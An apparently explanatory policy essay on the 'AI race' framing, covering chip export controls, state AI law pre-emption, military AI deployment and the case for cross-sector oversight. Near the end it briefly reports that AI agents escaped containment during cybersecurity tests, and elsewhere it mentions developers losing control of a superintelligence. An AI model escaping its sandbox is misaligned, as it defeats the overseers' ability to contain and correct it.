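In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, objects to the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor". He expects a fragmented competition that neither the United States nor China will dominate. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre's summary of their essay "The Real AI Race", divides the competition into five races. In four of them, countries compete to invent AI, use it in national security, use it in the economy and supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which the United States and China should both avoid.

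The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the spread of AI through the economy matters most. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) presents his proposal to replace the "sprint" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as the best people, with a "diffusion marathon". His historical evidence comes from his book on earlier industrial revolutions in Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan, which Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) discusses. For example, German chemists made many of the great discoveries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States had more engineers of ordinary skill who could put new machines to work in every industry. The weakness of this evidence is that no earlier technology could help invent its own successor, as AI might.

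Michael Horowitz predicted "many AI arms races" in Foreign Policy's *The Algorithms of August* (2018). Battleships and nuclear weapons were hardware with one purpose, but AI is software that many countries can write or adapt for different tasks. Späth divides the competition by country instead. Späth thinks the best frontier model may decide whether the United States or China leads the world, but that other countries can get good enough AI from open-weight models and should concentrate on choosing whom to depend on.

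Setting military AI aside, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that if a country lets unsafe AI into its hospitals, its own patients suffer. They compare this with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons, which threaten other countries, but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents happen at home and turned many voters against them.

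| View | What countries compete over | What a government should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Single race | The best models and the chips behind them | Build faster and keep rivals from catching up |
| Kahl and Mitre | Invention, security, the economy and global infrastructure | Compete in all four and cooperate narrowly on safety |
| Ding | Use of AI throughout the economy | Help ordinary organisations adopt it |
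| Späth | Frontier models for two countries, reliable access for the rest | Outside those two, choose suppliers and diversify them |
| Horowitz | Many separate military tasks | Watch more countries than one rival |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little, outside military use | Make institutions better able to withstand failures |

People with these views disagree about what to do partly because they expect different futures. Webster (2025) argues in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that the United States should go all out if AGI is imminent, but do almost the opposite if AI resembles the dot-com bubble.

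Narayanan and Kapoor think experts will not settle that question soon, so they prefer policies that help in several futures. This approach, which they call resilience, includes collecting evidence of harm, strengthening defences against hackers and keeping AI from becoming the property of a few companies. They oppose nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful models to a few trusted developers, because it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers. They admit that if superintelligence is possible, spreading powerful models widely could make it harder to control.

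In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats resilience as a competitive advantage. Jackson measures a country's success by its gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that gains $500 billion a year from AI and loses $200 billion would be behind one that gains $400 billion and loses $50 billion.

### Why racing could be self-defeating

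A government could accept everything in the dominance doctrine and still have good reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if superintelligence lets one country disarm another, the country that is behind has a motive to attack the leader's data centres before the system is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a foreign army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

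Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the first country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one half, so inspections that raise p can change the best choice. If racing against a rival that held back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of p, and trust would not help. The argument thus depends on whether governments believe that winning would be dangerous even for the winner.

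Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because they think a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. METR's assessment makes this less likely, because the acceleration it measured took place in a company that sells its models to the public, and the same research produces better commercial products.

Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it could start the race that supporters of the rush want to win.

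### Who is ahead depends on the measure

American companies build the best general-purpose models. In October 2026, four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Mantell and Stewart. Kahl and Mitre estimate that China's best models are only months behind. But Chinese developers release the best open-weight models, so a foreign company or army that wants to run AI on its own computers may well choose a Chinese one.

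The ranking is different in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China also has far more factory workers, so its lead over the United States in robots per worker was much smaller in 2023. South Korea was well ahead of both that year.

Which country leads in business use of AI can depend on whether a survey measures any use or full implementation. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 decision-makers around the world by the software company SAS, more Chinese than American organisations used generative AI, but more American ones had fully implemented it.

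| Measure | Leader | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose model | United States | Chinese models are some months behind |
| New factory robots, 2024 | China | About nine times as many as the United States |
| Factory robots per 10,000 workers, 2023 | South Korea | 1,012, against 470 in China and 295 in the United States |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | China | 83%, against 65% in the United States |
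| Organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 | United States | 24%, against 19% in China |
| Cheap drones in daily combat | Ukraine | Thousands a day, many with a pilot throughout |
| AI targeting in a major air campaign | United States | No public evidence of Chinese use in war |
| Capacity to build drones | China | More than 80% of the world market |

The survey is old for such a fast-moving technology, and many factory robots repeat fixed movements without much AI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. This is a general judgement about deployment, and supporting it would require comparable figures from the United States and China for each kind of use.

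An average of these rows would not be very informative, because the right weights depend on the purpose. An American general worried about a long war over Taiwan should care more about drone factories than about a model's test scores, while someone defending a bank from hackers should care more about the models. Levite and Platias warn that the greatest danger for the United States is mistaking a lead in one domain for a strategy that can meet the whole Chinese challenge.

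### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy reflected a growing belief among Biden administration officials that AGI might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Chips were the input China could least easily replace.

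The idea of a single AI race decided by advanced chips fits frontier models best, since training them takes enormous numbers of those chips. It also fits cybersecurity, where a country with more chips can run more copies of a model to look for flaws. It fits cheap drones and factory robots much less well. Ukraine's $300 guidance modules do not need a data centre, and China already makes most of the world's small drones.

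The controls block chip sales to Chinese hospitals and carmakers as well as to China's armed forces. Späth reports that the United States uses ASML's dependence on American components to press the Netherlands to refuse export licences, although China is one of ASML's largest markets. In May 2026 members of Congress proposed a law that would require allies to follow American controls.

Defenders of the controls answer that nobody can separate civilian from military chips, so a weaker rule would protect nothing. Kahl and Mitre partly credit the controls for America's lead in models. Epoch AI found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which suggests that the controls affect something China cannot easily replace.

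Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, calls the controls misguided. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. China is trying to develop its own chips. A rule from late 2025 requires its chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they expand, and former ASML engineers have built a copy of the company's most advanced machine, although it was unclear in mid-2026 whether the copy fully worked. China might have done this without the controls, since it already wanted its own chip industry before 2022.

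Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. That is about 1% of what the largest American technology companies invested in AI infrastructure in 2025, but it would matter much more to a Chinese developer with a small budget.

Both sides in this dispute say they want America to win the race, but they disagree about whether winning means having the best model or the most customers. That disagreement may help explain why policy has been so unstable. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again three months later, and then agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200. America's lead of a few months cannot settle the dispute, because it could be the result of export controls or of higher spending by American companies.

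### Overriding state AI laws

Opponents of American AI laws have often cited competition with China. According to Transformer, a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) links the same idea to Trump's decision to cancel Biden's safety reporting requirements for AI companies.

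In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Three weeks later the White House published its milder Action Plan, under which agencies should consider a state's AI rules when distributing AI-related funds but also respect "prudent" state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this approach depends on judges and Congress.

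The idea of a single AI race fits laws that apply to frontier developers, because a long testing requirement could delay a new model. Most state laws cover matters that have little to do with those delays, such as hiring software, insurance decisions and fake sexual images. Letting an employer use a biased hiring tool, for example, would not help the United States build a better model than China. Overriding these laws would mainly affect job applicants, patients and other people whom AI might harm.

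Those who want one national rule reply that 50 different sets of rules slow everyone down, and they have a point, especially about small firms. If it cost $20,000 to comply with each state's law, covering the whole country would cost $1 million, which OpenAI would hardly notice but a company with ten employees might not be able to afford. This is a good argument for a single federal law that protects people at least as well as state laws do, but a weaker one for removing those laws before Congress has written a replacement. The strength of the argument does not depend on competition with China.

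The argument also depends on the assumption that China regulates less, but since 2023 Chinese companies have had to register public generative AI services with the government and pass security assessments. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear sign that rivalry has slowed regulation in either country. American state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

### Rapid military deployment

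The White House states in the Action Plan that the United States must adopt AI "aggressively" in its armed forces to remain the world's leading military power. The Pentagon turned this into its 30-day deadline for new models. Of the three policies, this one is most directly linked to rivalry between states, because an army's performance depends on what its opponent can do.

Späth argues that once one army can find and attack targets within minutes, its opponent has to match it or lose, and any step that still needs a person becomes the next bottleneck. Drones that lose their radio link can't wait for a person to approve an attack. Späth expects armies to give up human confirmation in such cases because they want to survive.

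That reasoning applies to the last seconds of a drone's flight and to defence against hackers or missiles. It applies much less to the office work that most users of the Pentagon's portal do, where an army gains little from having a new model this month instead of next. A deadline for new models also does not remove the obstacles that have delayed American drones.

The policy affects the soldiers who use new systems and the civilians near their targets, and neither group can opt out. Its defenders can fairly reply that soldiers and civilians may also die if an enemy has better systems. But the White House's Action Plan also warns that unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake, and proposes research to make them easier to understand and control. The plan's supporters therefore also have a reason to want the number of testing staff to grow along with deployment.

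Companies that sell to the Pentagon profit from this policy and have promoted the premise behind it. Transformer reports that Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI, cited China when urging Congress and the Pentagon to spend more, while winning large defence contracts. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' warnings may still be true, but their financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't stand to profit.

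### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, contributors argue that believing in an AI race can create one. If American leaders describe AI as a contest for dominance, Chinese leaders have reason to prepare for one, and those preparations then seem to confirm the American view. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, adds that domestic pressure can drive such competitions as much as real danger does.

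The economist Diane Coyle traces the idea of a single AI race partly to business. In *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she argues that the leading American and Chinese companies compete for market share, where one company's gain is often another's loss, and that people wrongly assume countries compete the same way. For example, an American hospital does not become worse because a Chinese hospital adopts a good diagnostic tool.

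China's published plans give some support to the view that Americans have misread their rival. Its main AI strategy, AI+, focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as it probably would for a state-led push to build AGI. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and published plans might not reveal a secret government project.

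The United States has raced against an imaginary lead before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and this belief helped to justify a large American build-up. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful by 1961, fewer than the United States. It then built up its own forces, partly in response to the American build-up and partly because of the Cuban missile crisis and other events.

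There is little direct evidence about AI. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is consistent with the expected mechanism, but it is one person's account.

An experiment tested a smaller part of the claim. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. Different groups read a nationalist message about AI, a message about the dangers of an arms race, or one about humanity's common interests, while a control group read none of these. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. On average people mildly agreed with both, and their rating of one barely predicted their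 rating of the other. Those who had read about the dangers preferred cooperation to investment.

The experiment suggests that wording can influence opinion, and that most people don't see competition and cooperation as opposites. It doesn't show that describing AI as a race changes what governments do, because the participants were members of the public who read one short text in 2018, while officials hear the same message for years from advisers, companies and rivals. A better test would be to give American and Chinese officials identical intelligence reports, describe the situation as a race to only half of them, and compare the policies they choose.

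### What separate policies for each domain can miss

A government that rejected the idea of a single AI race could make the opposite mistake and leave AI entirely to the regulators of medicine, roads, finance and defence. If the same model were used in several of these fields, each regulator would see only part of what it does.

Suppose a model normally contributes to one serious failure a month in each of six sectors, each with its own regulator, and a new version doubles the rate. Each regulator now sees about two failures a month. If failures occur at random, a sector would have two or more in 26% of normal months, so none of the regulators has much reason to worry. An office that pooled their reports would see about 12 failures a month instead of six. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only 2% of normal months, so the office would have good reason to investigate.

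Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences close to where people use AI, because a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a salesperson or a thief, and a spam filter or a trained employee is more likely than the model to tell them apart. This argument is strong for fraud but weaker for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, since slow organisations may install their defences months after attackers get the model.

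Some dangers also arise before a model is used in any domain. *Sovereign Agents*, a CNAS paper by Ben Hayum, reports that four leading developers disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. A regulator of hospitals or cars would not have been responsible for those tests, and would not have examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR could study that speedup only because the company gave it access.

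Governments can test models before release and collect reports of failures from every sector without accepting that one country must win an AI race. The tests could reveal that an agent can escape its sandbox or that a model helps people attack common software. But they could not show whether tired doctors would approve a model's mistakes, or whether a welfare agency would stop sending letters after a tribunal ruled against it.
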